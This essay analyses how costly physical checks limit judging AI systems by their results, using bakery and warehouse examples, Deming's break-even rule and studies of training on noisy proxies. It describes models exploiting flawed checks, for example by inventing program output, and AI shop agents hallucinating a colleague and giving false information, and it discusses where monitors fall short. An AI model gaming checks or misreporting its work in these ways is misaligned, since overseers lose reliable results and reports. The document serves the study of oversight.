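# The cost of physical checks as a limit on overseeing AI by its results

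## Overseeing AI by results, and why physical results are costly to check

Outcome-based oversight means rewarding, accepting or rejecting an AI system's work based on its results. It appeals to people who know what they want but cannot follow how the system produces it. Software results are often easy to see, because a program passes or fails its tests and a computer can run them thousands of times a day. But AI systems now also run experiments, pack orders and help inspect pipes and bridges, where the result is the state of a physical object that somebody has to go and measure.

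People use results in three ways. In training, a result becomes a reward, a number that the training procedure uses to make the behaviour that earned it more frequent. In evaluation, a developer or buyer runs the finished system on a set of tasks and counts the successes, usually to decide whether to deploy it. In service, the customer looks at the result of a single piece of work and accepts it or sends it back. These uses need very different amounts of checking. Training can require many thousands of scored attempts and an evaluation perhaps a few hundred, while acceptance in principle requires checking every item for as long as the system runs.

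When a bakery lets an AI controller run its oven, the *outcome*, meaning the state of the world that people asked the AI to bring about, is a loaf baked through to the middle. Cutting the loaf open is a *physical check*, a direct measurement of the outcome that people trust enough to settle whether the task succeeded. Cut loaves are harder to sell, so the bakery uses a camera to measure crust colour. Crust colour is a *proxy*, a cheaper signal used in place of the physical check. A *false pass* occurs when the camera records a success for a loaf that is brown outside but raw inside. A *false fail* occurs when the camera rejects a pale loaf that is baked through.

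Now suppose the bakery trains the controller on the camera's score. A very hot oven browns the crust fast, so training will tend to favour very hot ovens, and the scores will climb while the middles stay wet. This is *reward hacking*, earning a high score without achieving the outcome the score stands for. The controller need not intend to deceive anyone. Raw loaves that pass the camera's check would otherwise be an occasional nuisance, but training on the score makes the conditions that produce them more common.

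An overseer could judge the process by reviewing how the controller set the heat and the timing, and approving or rejecting those steps regardless of how the bread turned out. Judging by results means checking only the bread, so the overseer doesn't need to understand the steps. The case for judging the process is stronger when the bread is too expensive to check.

### Where the cost comes from

The most obvious cost is money for labour, materials and equipment. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) gives the example of a materials scientist looking for a new catalyst among a nearly endless list of molecular structures, each costly to make and test. An AI agent can score great numbers of candidates on a computer, but someone still has to make the high scorers and measure them in a lab to find out whether they work. Robot testing has the same problem and is more tedious. World Labs'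 *Real-to-sim-to-real (R2S2R) as a scalable engine for training and evaluating robot policies* (2026) describes substantial manual effort for each new task or setting, and failures that are slow to identify and costly to recover from. The company has simulation tools to promote, but the claim is plausible, since someone has to clean up after a robot drops a jar before the next trial can start.

Physical checks can also be slow, and spending more money often doesn't speed them up. In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, the AI researcher Jason Wei gives the example of a diet of only bison and broccoli. Anyone can propose it, but finding out whether it benefits a general population would take years. An AI system that keeps working during such a wait can repeat an undetected mistake hundreds of times before the first result arrives.

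Some checks destroy the product they test, so a maker can't run them on the items it sells, however much it spends. For example, a car maker tests whether an airbag inflates properly by firing it, and a fired airbag is scrap. The maker's confidence in the airbags it sells therefore rests on tests of others from the same production line.

Other checks leave the thing intact but take it out of use. To examine the inner wall of a drinking-water tank up close, a utility may have to drain it, and the town does without that storage until the tank is full again. When a highway agency closes a bridge lane for an inspection, drivers lose time that appears in no inspection budget. A manager who compares the price of a camera with the price of an inspector can easily overlook these losses.

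Physical checks can also endanger the inspector. Sewers can hold toxic gas or too little oxygen to breathe, so a person who climbs down to look at a repaired joint needs a gas meter, a harness and a colleague at the surface. Sending a robot with a camera removes the danger, but it replaces the physical check with a proxy unless the picture is good enough to show whether the repair holds.

Rare failures are expensive to find even when each check is cheap, because finding one takes so many checks. Suppose an automated pharmacy puts the wrong drug in one bag out of 10,000. A pharmacist who opens 100 bags has about a 1 percent chance of finding a mistake, so finding none is almost no evidence that such rare mistakes don't happen. To have an even chance of finding one, the pharmacist would have to open roughly 6,900 bags, which would take about 115 hours at a minute per bag.

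### Why this matters for training

Wei's diet example is part of a more general argument. Many tasks, such as sudoku, are far easier to verify than to solve. Wei proposes a "verifier's law" that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train an AI to do it, and defines verifiability by five conditions.

1. Objective truth: everyone agrees on what a good solution is.
2. Speed: checking a solution takes a few seconds.
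3. Scale: it is possible to check many solutions at the same time.
4. Low noise: the result of the check follows the real quality of the solution as closely as possible.
5. Continuous reward: the check ranks solutions from worse to better. Where it gives only right or wrong, an average over many examples can serve instead.

Physical tasks are nearly always slow to check, and it is usually hard to check many at a time. Ten thousand checks of three seconds each, run one after another, take a little over eight hours, while ten thousand checks of one week each take about 192 years. Running them in parallel saves time, but a bakery would have to buy more ovens to do so, whereas checks on a computer only require renting more machines for an afternoon. Wei attributes the digital world's faster progress to its faster iteration.

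Physical tasks do better on the other conditions. People can generally agree on whether a loaf is raw. Weight, temperature and chemical yield come in degrees, so a continuous reward is often available. Where the result is only yes or no, Wei's remedy of averaging needs many checks, which are scarce for physical tasks. Noise varies by field. Spescha (2026) argues in *Why Some Sciences Achieve More Rapid Progress* that physical experiments can give more accurate results than work with data alone, because errors are easier to detect and correct in a tangible set-up. Zitnik (2026), however, writes in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* that each biomedical test is slow, expensive and only partly informative, whereas in mathematics and program search, where checking costs almost nothing, methods that generate and score huge numbers of candidates have improved bounds on problems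 that had been open for decades.

Physical results therefore shouldn't be treated as one category, because some are much harder to check than others. Spescha finds that tests of small physical objects are faster, cheaper and easier to run in parallel than tests of large systems without clear boundaries. For example, laboratories can test AI-designed proteins in batches, but engineers don't build many copies of a bridge to compare how long they last.

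A proxy can help meet some of the five conditions while making others harder to meet. The bakery's camera takes a fraction of a second per loaf and can watch every oven at once, which solves the problems of speed and scale. But it adds noise, because crust colour is only loosely related to the state of the middle.

Wei's main evidence for the law is that most AI benchmarks have been easy to verify and that AI has so far solved them. But Wei also observes that a benchmark that failed the first four conditions would struggle to become popular. The record therefore includes few hard-to-check tasks and cannot show how much worse training works on them. Wei's explanation for the law is more persuasive than this record. When checks are quick and plentiful, training can adjust a neural network many times, with a strong signal for each adjustment.

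### Whether checking gets cheaper too

If AI lowers the price of doing work, it might lower the price of checking it as well. The economists Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, argue that the first price falls much faster. Their model gives each task two costs, which in words come to this:

- cost to automate = complexity of the task ÷ (computing power × accumulated knowledge)
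- cost to verify = wage of an expert × time until the truth comes out ÷ experience of the expert

Doubling the computing power halves the cost to automate, but computing power is not part of the formula for the cost to verify. The waiting time in that formula is the whole period in which an error could go undetected, not just the time someone spends checking. It ranges from milliseconds for a faulty line of code to years for a venture capital investment. Experience shortens the wait, since an expert can often foresee how something will turn out. But experts also charge more, and if their wages rise faster than their speed, verification becomes more expensive even though it takes less time.

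Catalini and colleagues derive a "measurability gap" from these two costs, which is the share of tasks that AI can do for less than a human wage, minus the share that people can afford to verify. The gap widens as computing power grows, and more tasks enter what they call the runaway risk zone, where automation is cheap, verification costs more than anyone will pay, and competition pushes firms to deploy AI anyway. They also expect the number of verifiers to shrink, because people become experts by doing the routine work that AI takes over.

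The two formulas are assumptions in a theoretical model and do not come from data on what checks cost. The most important assumption is that verification remains tied to human time. An obvious objection is that instruments and AI make checking easier too. A probe thermometer, for example, reads the temperature in the middle of a loaf of bread and leaves only a small hole. Wei points out that preparing an answer key or a good set of test cases beforehand can turn a tedious check into a quick one. *Redrawing the AI Map* (2026), a theory of how firms assemble work from AI agents, similarly says that where verification is hard only because nobody has invested in the tools, it should get easier as evaluation technology improves.

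Part of this disagreement is about what "verification" means. Catalini and colleagues reclassify any check that becomes measurable, such as a software test, as execution, so by definition only humans do verification. The substantive disagreement is over how much checking is left for them to do.

Mathematics, where machines now check proofs at almost no cost, offers some evidence on that. *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity* (El Louadi, 2026) examined ten results that OpenAI published in August 2026 with proofs that a computer can check line by line. Computer checking spared experts from reading the proofs, which came to 20.6 megabytes. Experts still had to read the formal statements to make sure that each proof was about the intended question, but these came to only 55.6 kilobytes, a 379th of the volume. The statements contained 218 custom definitions, however, and four weeks after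 publication one of the ten results was still in dispute over whether its formal statement had the intended meaning.

Using one AI to check another is a weaker form of the reply. Catalini told Murray, in *Seeing real value from AI*, that it creates a false sense of confidence, because two systems that share assumptions can reinforce the same errors. This objection applies much less to a thermometer, because its faults are unrelated to the oven controller's. Catalini and colleagues also recommend "observability" tools, which condense an AI's behaviour into signals an expert can read quickly. So they too expect technology to lower the cost of verification, though not by itself and not fast enough.

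The reply holds for only some of the burdens of physical checks. Better instruments reduce labour and can keep people out of sewers, but they don't shorten the years a diet trial needs, and they help little with checking the airbag. Automated laboratories are the most ambitious attempt to reduce these burdens. Google DeepMind, which is investing in them, concedes that they suit only some fields, are expensive to build and cannot make cell lines grow faster. The Stanford data scientist James Zou told Hall, in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, that such laboratories are mostly limited to automating some chemistry experiments, and that work with animals is much harder to automate.

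So Catalini, Hui and Wu may be right about physical work, but their formula captures only part of the reason. It includes the wait for a result but not the scrapped airbag or the drained tank, which would still cost money if human time were free. An expert who shortens the wait by predicting a physical result is supplying a proxy for it.

### The backlog of untested hypotheses

Researchers have tried to measure this imbalance in science. *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026), a study by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech, combined records of AI use with a survey of 637 scientists in the United States and Britain. The scientists reported that AI saved them just under seven hours a week. Asked about the past two years, 44 percent said their main bottleneck had moved towards later stages such as physical experiments and data collection, and 41 percent said their backlog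 of untested hypotheses had grown.

Checking also took up part of the time saved. Among those who saved time, nearly nine in ten spent more than a tenth of it verifying the AI's output, and 46 percent spent more than a quarter. The share was highest in health and life sciences. Codreanu told Gamble (2026), in *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science*, that a mathematician verifies by reviewing a proof, but in physical fields checking the model's output means running the experiment.

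These figures fit the argument that work gets done faster than it can be checked, but they don't prove it. They are scientists' own impressions, and 59 percent did not report a growing backlog. The survey recruited through online panels, which Hall notes may have brought in too many frequent users of AI. A longer backlog could also contain either discoveries that nobody has the lab time to confirm or ideas not worth testing. The study did not assess the quality of the hypotheses, though Codreanu suspects that many are worth considering.

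In at least one case, a lab test contradicted an expert's well-reasoned choice. Gary Peltz of Stanford was looking for existing drugs that might treat liver scarring. He chose two candidates based on long experience, and Google's Co-Scientist agent chose three. Google DeepMind reports that neither of Peltz's drugs showed any benefit in live human liver cells, while two of the agent's blocked the scarring.

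A laboratory that cannot test every hypothesis has to choose among them, and Codreanu suggested to Gamble that AI could help by scoring them for feasibility, novelty and expected value. Such a score would itself be a proxy, and the laboratory would never run the experiments on the lowest-ranked hypotheses that could show the ranking to be wrong.

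## Stating the outcome and pricing each way to check it, with a warehouse example

To judge an AI by its results, an overseer first has to state the result as a claim that could turn out to be false. For a warehouse packing robot, the claim could be "when the robot seals a box, the box contains every item on the order, in the right size and number, and nothing else", which one missing sock would make false. "The robots pack orders well" is too vague, because nobody could say which box would disprove it.

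The wording also determines whose mistakes count. If the claim is about the moment the customer opens the box, a vase that breaks in the delivery van counts as a failure, even though the robot packed the right vase. A warehouse can reasonably choose either moment, but it should choose before it sees the results.

Some outcomes are cheap to check even when the work is physical. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that the AI safety company Andon Labs gave an AI agent called Luna $100,000 and told it to open a shop in San Francisco and make a profit. Anyone with access to the accounts can see whether the shop has made one. By September 2026 about $60,000 was left, according to an SFGate article quoted in Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026). But the balance doesn't show whether the candles in the stock record are on the shelf,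 so that needs a separate check.

It also helps to keep the written claim outside the AI system. Luna wrote an attendance policy for the shop's staff and then lost track of it. One worker was late for 17 of 23 shifts. Stan reports that Luna gave warnings and arranged training for months, but recommended dismissal only after Andon Labs told it to search its memory for its own rules. The lateness was easy to observe, but nothing had made Luna compare it with the policy.

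### The ladder of checks

The next step is to list every available way of testing the claim, from the cheapest to the dearest, including those that nobody uses yet. For each one, the overseer records four things:

- the price, including costs that fall on other people
- the delay before the result arrives
- the false-pass rate, which is the share of failed tasks that the check records as successes
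- whether the AI can influence the reading

An invented warehouse will serve as the example. Its robots pack 10,000 orders a day, 500 of them wrongly. A camera above the packing station flags 200 orders as suspicious, of which 150 really are wrong. It passes the other 9,800, including 350 wrong ones. Opening an order to look inside costs $2, and a wrong delivery costs the warehouse $30. Its ladder might look like this:

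| Check | Price | Delay | Wrong orders it passes | Can the AI influence it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot's packing log | Nothing extra | None | Nearly all, if the log only repeats the order | Yes, the AI writes it |
| Scale under the box | Almost nothing | Seconds | Swaps of similar weight | Yes, if the AI maintains the list of expected weights |
| Camera above the box | Almost nothing once installed | Seconds | 350 of 500, or 70% | Yes, by how it arranges the items |
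| Driver's photograph | A few seconds of the driver's time | Hours or days | All of them, if the box is closed | Hardly |
| Stock count | A worker's time, spread over many orders | Days or weeks | Mistakes that cancel each other out | Yes, if the AI keeps the stock record |
| Opening the box | $2 | Minutes | Almost none | Only if the AI can tell which boxes people will open |
| Customer complaint | $30 | Days or weeks | Those that customers don't report | Yes, if the AI answers the customers |

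Opening the box is the physical check, and the other checks are proxies. The driver's photograph is good evidence that the parcel reached the right door, but it doesn't show what is inside. A careless manager could still count it as proof of a successful order.

A scale compares the weight of the box with the expected total for its items. It has to allow for small variations in packaging, so if it tolerates 20 grams either way, it will pass an order with a 15-gram lipstick missing. It will also pass a blue shirt in place of a red one, though the camera would probably catch that mistake. Both would pass a medium shirt in place of a large one if the wrapping were identical, so a second cheap check doesn't help with mistakes like that.

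Complaints are the most expensive check in the table, though they look free because customers send them without being asked. The warehouse gets one only after it has sent out a wrong order and lost the $30. Complaints are also incomplete. A customer who receives a more expensive item than the one ordered may keep quiet, and a birthday present may stay wrapped for a month.

The false-pass rate is the hardest column to fill in. The warehouse can get prices from suppliers and time the delays, but to find out how many wrong orders the camera passes, somebody has to open orders that it passed. People also easily confuse this rate with the share of passed orders that are wrong. The camera passes 70 percent of wrong orders, but only 3.6 percent of the orders it passes are wrong, because those 350 mistakes are spread among 9,800 passed orders. Without any camera, 95 percent of orders would be correct,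 compared with 96.4 percent of the orders the camera passes. A manager who heard only the second figure might conclude that the camera is excellent.

### Stock counts and the records behind them

A stock count checks packing indirectly. If a robot packs conditioner instead of shampoo, the warehouse ends up with one more bottle of shampoo and one fewer of conditioner than its stock record shows. A worker who counts both shelves will find the discrepancy but won't learn which order caused it. The worker can attribute the discrepancy to the robot only if the record was right beforehand.

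Stock records often don't match what is on the shelf. DeHoratius and Raman (2008), in *Inventory Record Inaccuracy*, examined nearly 370,000 records from 37 stores of one retailer and found that 65 percent were wrong. The data come from a single retailer some two decades ago, and the figure counts a record that is off by one item the same as one that is off by fifty. Still, it shows that a large company can operate with mostly wrong records. Stores commonly let software reorder goods when the recorded stock falls below a set level. If the record shows six bottles on an empty shelf, the software orders nothing, and the shelf stays empty while the data look fine.

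*Inventory Record Inaccuracy* attributes 26.4 percent of the variation in errors to differences between product categories and only 2.7 percent to differences between stores, which leaves about 71 percent among individual products within the same store and category. So a retailer with this pattern would learn more from counting many kinds of product in a few stores than from counting only shampoo in all of them. Auditing practices were among the factors associated with fewer errors, and a more complex store environment was associated with more.

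Record errors can also start in the distribution centre, before shoppers or shop staff handle the stock. Supply Chain Management Review describes a large electronics retailer where 25 percent of the product records were already wrong before a new store opened, which suggests that the errors came from there. This is anecdotal, as the magazine acknowledges, but it matters for judging packing robots because a robot that follows a wrong record to the wrong bin will pack the wrong item and log a success.

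Automated counting makes checks cheaper and faster. Trax, a company that tracks goods on shop shelves, at first had people photograph the shelves. Fortune (2019) reported that it had since developed small wireless cameras that attach to the edge of a shelf and send eight images an hour. A person could not count nearly that often, but a camera there may see only the front row, where one remaining bottle with empty space behind it looks much like a full shelf.

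AI systems that advise warehouse managers depend on such data too. *Real-world grounding in agentic AI* (2026), by a researcher who has worked with Amazon's warehouse technology team, describes Project Eluna, an AI agent that reads data on the state of conveyor belts and robots, anticipates bottlenecks and recommends actions to managers. To keep such agents realistic, the article proposes software verifiers that check each planned action against physical laws and safety limits before anyone carries it out. These checks could prevent a robot from swinging a heavy load too fast, but they would not catch a blue shirt in place of a red one, because that mistake breaks no law of physics.

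The article also suggests that an agent should ask for human help when its uncertainty passes a threshold. That would be a cheap way to choose which orders to open, and better than choosing by habit. But it would miss mistakes the agent makes confidently, such as those caused by a wrong stock record.

### AI managers that depend on what people tell them

Shops run by AI agents show how the price of each check matters when the AI has to pay for it. In *Project Vend*, the AI company Anthropic and Andon Labs let a version of Anthropic's model Claude run a small shop in Anthropic's office for about a month in 2025. The agent was told that Andon Labs charged by the hour for physical work, such as restocking or inspecting the machine, but answered questions for free. Because it was also told to make a profit, it had a reason to ask whether the shelves were full rather than pay someone to look.

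The agent's account of what people had told it was also unreliable. It once hallucinated a conversation about restocking with someone called Sarah at Andon Labs, where no such person existed. An overseer who accepts "a colleague confirmed it" as evidence needs to be able to contact that colleague.

Newer models and better tools made the shop more successful, and Anthropic's follow-up, *Project Vend* (December 2025), reports that weeks with a loss became rare. But when an employee claimed to have seen people take items from the fridge without paying, the agent accepted the story. It asked which items were missing so it could demand payment from the unknown thieves, then tried to hire the employee as a security guard. Counting the items in the fridge and comparing the total with the sales record would have tested the claim for a few minutes' pay.

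Using AI to monitor the agents' messages doesn't close this gap. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) covers seven vending machines run by AI agents, which occasionally gave customers false information, for instance about the status of special orders. The company thinks most of these errors were unintentional. It had other AI models read the agents' messages for signs of misbehaviour, but these models were given only short stretches of text and often couldn't verify whether an agent was telling the truth. Longer stretches would reveal more contradictions, but not whether a parcel had arrived if every message about it was wrong.

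Andon Labs has since moved on to whole shops and cafés, where AI agents make the decisions and hire people for the physical tasks (Fortune, 2026). In *On Running a Real Business*, a post Andon Market published soon after opening, its agent Luna writes that its tools include inventory and sales data, but that it has no body and has to ask staff when something physical needs doing. One clerk told *IEEE Spectrum*, as quoted by Slashdot, that he sometimes ignores Luna's requests to check something in the back because he doesn't want to leave the sales floor unattended. Luna can request such a check with one message, but carrying it out leaves nobody watching the goods for several minutes.

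Luna also looks at photographs of the shop, and has repeatedly mistaken a built-in electrical cover for a loose coaster and asked the clerk to remove it. Each of these false fails wastes a little of the clerk's time. A better image model would probably fix this, but it wouldn't help with the back room if nobody goes in to take a picture.

Sometimes outsiders have to do the checking. Willison (2026) quotes Andon Labs' account of an AI agent that ran a café in Stockholm and ordered 120 eggs although the café had no stove. The staff caught that mistake. The agent also applied to the police for an outdoor seating permit with a sketch of a street it had never seen, and the police had to send it back. Willison, a software developer, objects that such experiments take time from people who never agreed to take part. The objection applies to any warehouse that relies on complaints, since its customers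 inspect the goods without pay.

### Deming's break-even rule

Once the warehouse knows its prices, it can work out when opening an order pays for itself. W. Edwards Deming, a statistician known for his work on quality control, gave a simple rule for this in the book *Out of the Crisis*. SPC for Excel's *Inspecting Supplier Material* (2005), a newsletter on quality control, sets out the reasoning for parts that a factory buys from a supplier. For packed orders, the average costs per order come to this:

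- cost of opening every order = price of opening + error rate × cost of repacking
- cost of opening none = error rate × (loss from a wrong delivery + cost of repacking)

The warehouse has to repack a wrong order sooner or later, so that cost is the same on both sides and drops out. Opening therefore pays when the error rate multiplied by the loss is greater than the price of opening, or in other words when

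error rate > price of opening ÷ loss from a wrong delivery

In the invented warehouse, that is $2 ÷ $30, or about 6.7 percent. If a group of orders all have the same chance of being wrong, the cheapest choice is always to open all of them or none, because if opening one saves money on average, so does opening the next.

The rule can overturn intuitions about which error rates are alarming. In one of Deming's examples, a television maker tested every circuit it bought at $0.30 each, while a faulty circuit cost $30 to repair later. The break-even rate was therefore 1 percent, but only 0.015 percent of the circuits were faulty. Each television contained 60 circuits, so the company was wasting nearly $18 per set. In another, a department store could check a transaction for $0.25, and a mistake cost $500 to correct later. One transaction in a thousand was wrong, which was twice the break-even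 rate, so the store should have checked them all.

For the warehouse, the result depends on how the manager groups the orders:

| Group | Orders | Wrong | Error rate | Cost of opening all | Losses prevented | Deming's rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All orders | 10,000 | 500 | 5% | $20,000 | $15,000 | Open none |
| Flagged by the camera | 200 | 150 | 75% | $400 | $4,500 | Open all |
| Passed by the camera | 9,800 | 350 | 3.6% | $19,600 | $10,500 | Open none |

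Without the camera, the best policy is to open nothing and lose $15,000 a day. With it, the warehouse opens the 200 flagged orders and saves $4,100 a day, before paying for the camera. So a proxy that misses 70 percent of the mistakes can still be very useful for choosing which boxes to open, though it is weak evidence that the remaining boxes are right.

Averages can also hide orders that need separate treatment. Suppose some boxes contain heart medicine, and a wrong delivery of one costs $3,000 instead of $30. The break-even rate for those boxes is then under 0.07 percent, and the warehouse should open every one, even those the camera passed, unless it has good evidence that mistakes are rarer than that.

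The rule doesn't account for whether the robots could make fewer errors. Deming preferred improving the process to sorting good items from bad, and Curious Cat's *Deming Management Concepts* quotes his warning that "dependence on inspection is hazardous and costly". In the warehouse, cutting the error rate from 5 percent to 1 percent would save $12,000 a day without opening any boxes, nearly three times what the camera saves. But Papadakis, an engineer who worked on inspection technology, analysed several manufacturing examples and found that in some of them the improvements never came, so the factories had to keep inspecting everything.

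### Why open orders that the camera passed

A manager who follows the table will open the 200 flagged orders every day and none of the others. But the 3.6 percent figure that justifies this comes from the unopened orders, and it is known only because the example is invented. A real manager would see 150 wrong orders among the 200 opened, and might report an error rate of 1.5 percent when the true rate is 5 percent. This is *verification bias*, the error that arises when only the cases a proxy has singled out are physically checked.

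The rule does not recommend this much neglect. SPC for Excel cautions that "no inspection" still means inspecting enough to know that the supplier's process is stable. Papadakis notes that Deming's criterion assumes continuous monitoring with control charts, which plot measurements over time and show when a process has changed. The calculation in the table includes the value of opening an order to catch a mistake in it, but not the value of learning how many mistakes there are in the other orders.

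Suppose the warehouse opens 100 passed orders a day, chosen at random, at a cost of $200. On average it catches between three and four wrong orders, which prevents about $107 in losses. The net cost is $93 a day, a small waste by Deming's rule.

Suppose a clothing supplier starts to ship medium and large shirts in identical wrapping. The robots pack the wrong size in 630 more orders a day, and the camera passes them all. The passed group now contains 980 wrong orders, or 10 percent, well above the break-even rate. Opening every passed order would still cost $19,600 a day, but it would prevent $29,400 in losses, so the manager loses $9,800 a day by keeping the old policy. The flagged orders look the same as before, with 150 wrong out of 200.

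The manager would eventually hear about it from customers. Suppose complaints take a week to reveal the problem, while the random sample reveals it in two days because the number of wrong orders in it has jumped from three or four a day to about ten. Sampling then catches the problem five days sooner, which saves $49,000. A year of sampling costs about $34,000, so it pays for itself if something like this happens at least once every 17 months or so. If such problems are rarer, or if customers complain within a day or two, the manager may be better off with a smaller sample, though it takes a separate calculation to find how small the sample can be and still be informative.

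These figures probably understate the value of the sample. They are based on the manager responding by opening all 9,800 passed orders, but a worker who opens a box and finds the wrong shirt can also see why it is wrong. The warehouse could then put the two sizes on separate shelves with clear labels. If that solved the problem, it would save $18,900 a day, nearly twice as much as opening the boxes.

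## What can be rewarded in training when each check is expensive

The hypothetical warehouse could leave most of its boxes closed, but a developer training the robots needs a score for every attempt used in training. The usual way to train on results is *reinforcement learning*, in which an AI system makes a batch of attempts at a task and the training procedure adjusts it towards the better-scoring ones. The adjusted system then makes the next batch. Each adjustment has to be small, because a single success may be luck and doesn't show which actions mattered.

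In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a robot's control system in simulation over 40 rounds of 126 attempts, or 5,040 in all. If each attempt took two minutes on a real robot, including the time to put everything back, the same run would take 168 hours, or a week of nonstop work. At 11.4 minutes per attempt, the average for AISLE, a 2026 benchmark of hands-on laboratory work, it would take about 40 days.

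One run is rarely enough. *RLVP* (Li and Shi, 2026), a study of AI agents that learn from costly interactions, reports that single pilot runs showed dramatic speed-ups, which disappeared when Li and Shi repeated the runs with different random starting points. Five runs would take five weeks at two minutes per attempt and about 200 days at 11.4 minutes.

The cost varies even more. The warehouse's robots pack 5,040 orders in about half a day, and opening that many boxes at $2 each would cost $10,080, so the warehouse could afford to train on the physical check. A laboratory that pays $500 per test would need about $2.5 million for the same number of tests.

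With some training methods, the system learns nothing from many of these checks. Developers of language models often have the model try the same task several times and compare each reward with the group's average. If all the attempts succeed or all fail, every reward equals the average, and there is nothing to reinforce. For a success rate p and groups of n independent attempts, the chance of this happening is pⁿ + (1 − p)ⁿ. With groups of eight, a system that succeeds 2 percent of the time would learn nothing from 85 percent of its groups, and one that succeeds 95 percent of the time would learn nothing from 66 percent.

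### How mistakes in a cheap check slow training

A developer who can't afford physical checks may train on a proxy. Let a be its false-pass rate and b its false-fail rate, and let a recorded success earn 1 and a recorded failure 0. A share p of the attempts really succeed, and the check passes 1 − b of those. The other 1 − p fail, and it passes a of those. The expected reward is therefore

p(1 − b) + (1 − p)a = a + (1 − a − b)p

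The a at the front is the same for good and bad behaviour, so it cancels when the two are compared, but the factor 1 − a − b still shrinks the difference between them. If one way of packing succeeds 10 percentage points more often than another, their average rewards differ by only 10 × (1 − a − b) points. Individual rewards still vary about as much as before, so detecting a difference half as large takes four times as many attempts. The number of attempts needed is roughly proportional to 1/(1 − a − b)².

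With a = b = 0.1, the factor is 0.8, and training needs about 1.56 times as many attempts. The 5,040 attempts become about 7,900, and the week on the robot becomes 11 days. In *Reinforcement Learning with Perturbed Rewards*, Wang, Liu and Li (2018) proved an upper limit on the number of attempts that grows in the same way for one learning algorithm. Their method corrects the recorded rewards for checking errors. In this example, a recorded success would count as 1.125 and a recorded failure as −0.125, so that real successes earn 1 on average and real failures 0. The proof assumes that the developer knows both error rates, but the method can also estimate them when the true reward for an action never varies.

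The warehouse camera passes 70 percent of wrong orders and flags about 0.5 percent of correct ones. By the same rule, training on it would take about 58,000 attempts, roughly 11.5 times as many as training on opened boxes. The robots pack that many orders in six days, and nobody would have to open a box. The rule is rough because the scatter also depends on how often the robots succeed, but it suggests that training on even a camera this inaccurate would be much cheaper than training on opened boxes.

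Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, reached a similarly hopeful conclusion for language models. In their analysis, a system trained with random checking errors eventually becomes as good as one trained without them if 1 − a − b is above zero. At zero, the check passes successes and failures equally often, and the system learns nothing. Below zero, the check passes failures more often than successes, and training makes the system worse. The speed of learning depends on 1 − a − b rather than its square because the analysis uses the average adjustment and does not include chance variation between individual attempts.

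Their experiments on programming tasks, with rewards flipped at random, showed the predicted turning point at zero. But false passes did more harm than false fails. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, compares two of these runs in which the factor was 0.3. The model scored 14.6 when most errors were false passes and 16.0 when most were false fails. It scored 20.8 without errors, so slower learning also meant a worse result in a run of limited length.

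### When the system can find the false passes

The formula assumes that a and b stay the same whatever the system does. But if some behaviour reliably produces false passes, training makes it more common, as with the bakery's very hot ovens, and a rises. When a reaches 1, the expected reward is 1 − bp. Success then earns no more than failure, and slightly less if there are any false fails.

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) produced this effect deliberately in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*. They trained language models to add and subtract long decimals and built flaws into the check. In one test, the check accepted any answer close enough to the right one, much as a warehouse scale might tolerate a difference of 20 grams. The false-pass rate rose to nearly 100 percent within about 50 training steps, and real progress stalled. In another test, the check accepted any answer containing the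 word "python". A model learned to write a short program and invent its output. Gupta and Joshi report that its success rate ended at 0.6 percent, compared with 85.6 percent under a correct check.

The check's initial error rate poorly predicted how much it would harm training. When Egashira and colleagues narrowed the flawed check so that it accepted near misses on only one side of the right answer, it made fewer mistakes at first, but training went worse. Rejecting correct answers did much less harm than accepting wrong ones. Even when the check rejected every correct answer written in English, one model learned to answer in Chinese and then improved.

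However, AI systems don't always learn to exploit flawed checks. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026), Gupta and Joshi examined training on an existing set of software tests that let some faulty programs pass. Close to half of the undeserved reward went to programs with real bugs, but false passes did not become more common during training. They conclude that the harm depends less on how often a check errs than on whether the system can find the error and trigger it repeatedly.

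For a physical task, the developer needs to know why its checks sometimes pass failed work. If a camera checking a warehouse robot's orders misses wrong ones because sunlight sometimes hits the lens, the errors will mostly slow training. But if it misses them whenever one item covers another, the robot can learn to stack items so that wrong orders pass.

Error rates can also change simply because the system improves. Gupta and Joshi describe an AI verifier whose rate of rejecting wrong answers fell from 68 percent to 17 percent as the system producing the answers became stronger. A likely reason is that stronger systems' mistakes are more plausible. Although this was not measured during a training run, it is a good reason to measure a and b again before training ends.

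Using the true check occasionally can help. When Egashira and colleagues used it on one training step in ten, models that had stalled continued to improve, but more slowly. Where the flaw had made performance collapse, they needed the true check on every second step. In a run of 40 rounds with 126 attempts each, these schedules would require 504 and 2,520 physical checks, or $1,008 and $5,040 at the warehouse's price. But the models mostly kept the behaviour that exploited the flawed check and combined it with correct answers, so the flawed check still passed nearly everything.

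### Letting the system decide when to pay

A developer can let the system decide when a check is worth its cost, instead of fixing a schedule. *Active Reinforcement Learning* (Krueger, Evans and colleagues, 2020) describes a system that chooses an action at each step and also chooses whether to observe the reward at a cost. The goal is to maximise total reward, including rewards the system doesn't observe, minus the total cost of observing. One of the paper's examples is a clinical trial, where the reward is the patient's health and measuring it takes expensive tests.

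In the simplest version, the system chooses repeatedly among a few options whose quality never changes. The best strategy is to check the results for a while and then stop for good. After a step without a check, the system has no new information and less time left to use anything it learns, so a check that wasn't worth its cost then can't be worth it later.

A system that considers only the next check will stop checking too early, because one more check rarely changes which option looks best. Krueger and colleagues propose a rule that considers all the checks it would probably take to change the system's choice, and compares their total cost with the expected loss from settling now. Suppose a bakery would have to cut about 12 loaves at $3 each before it might change its mind about which of two oven settings is better. Under the simplest form of the rule, the bakery keeps cutting only while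 it expects to lose more than $36 by settling.

Stopping checks for good makes sense in that model only because nothing in it changes. If a clothing supplier starts to wrap medium and large shirts identically, a robot that has stopped checking won't find out.

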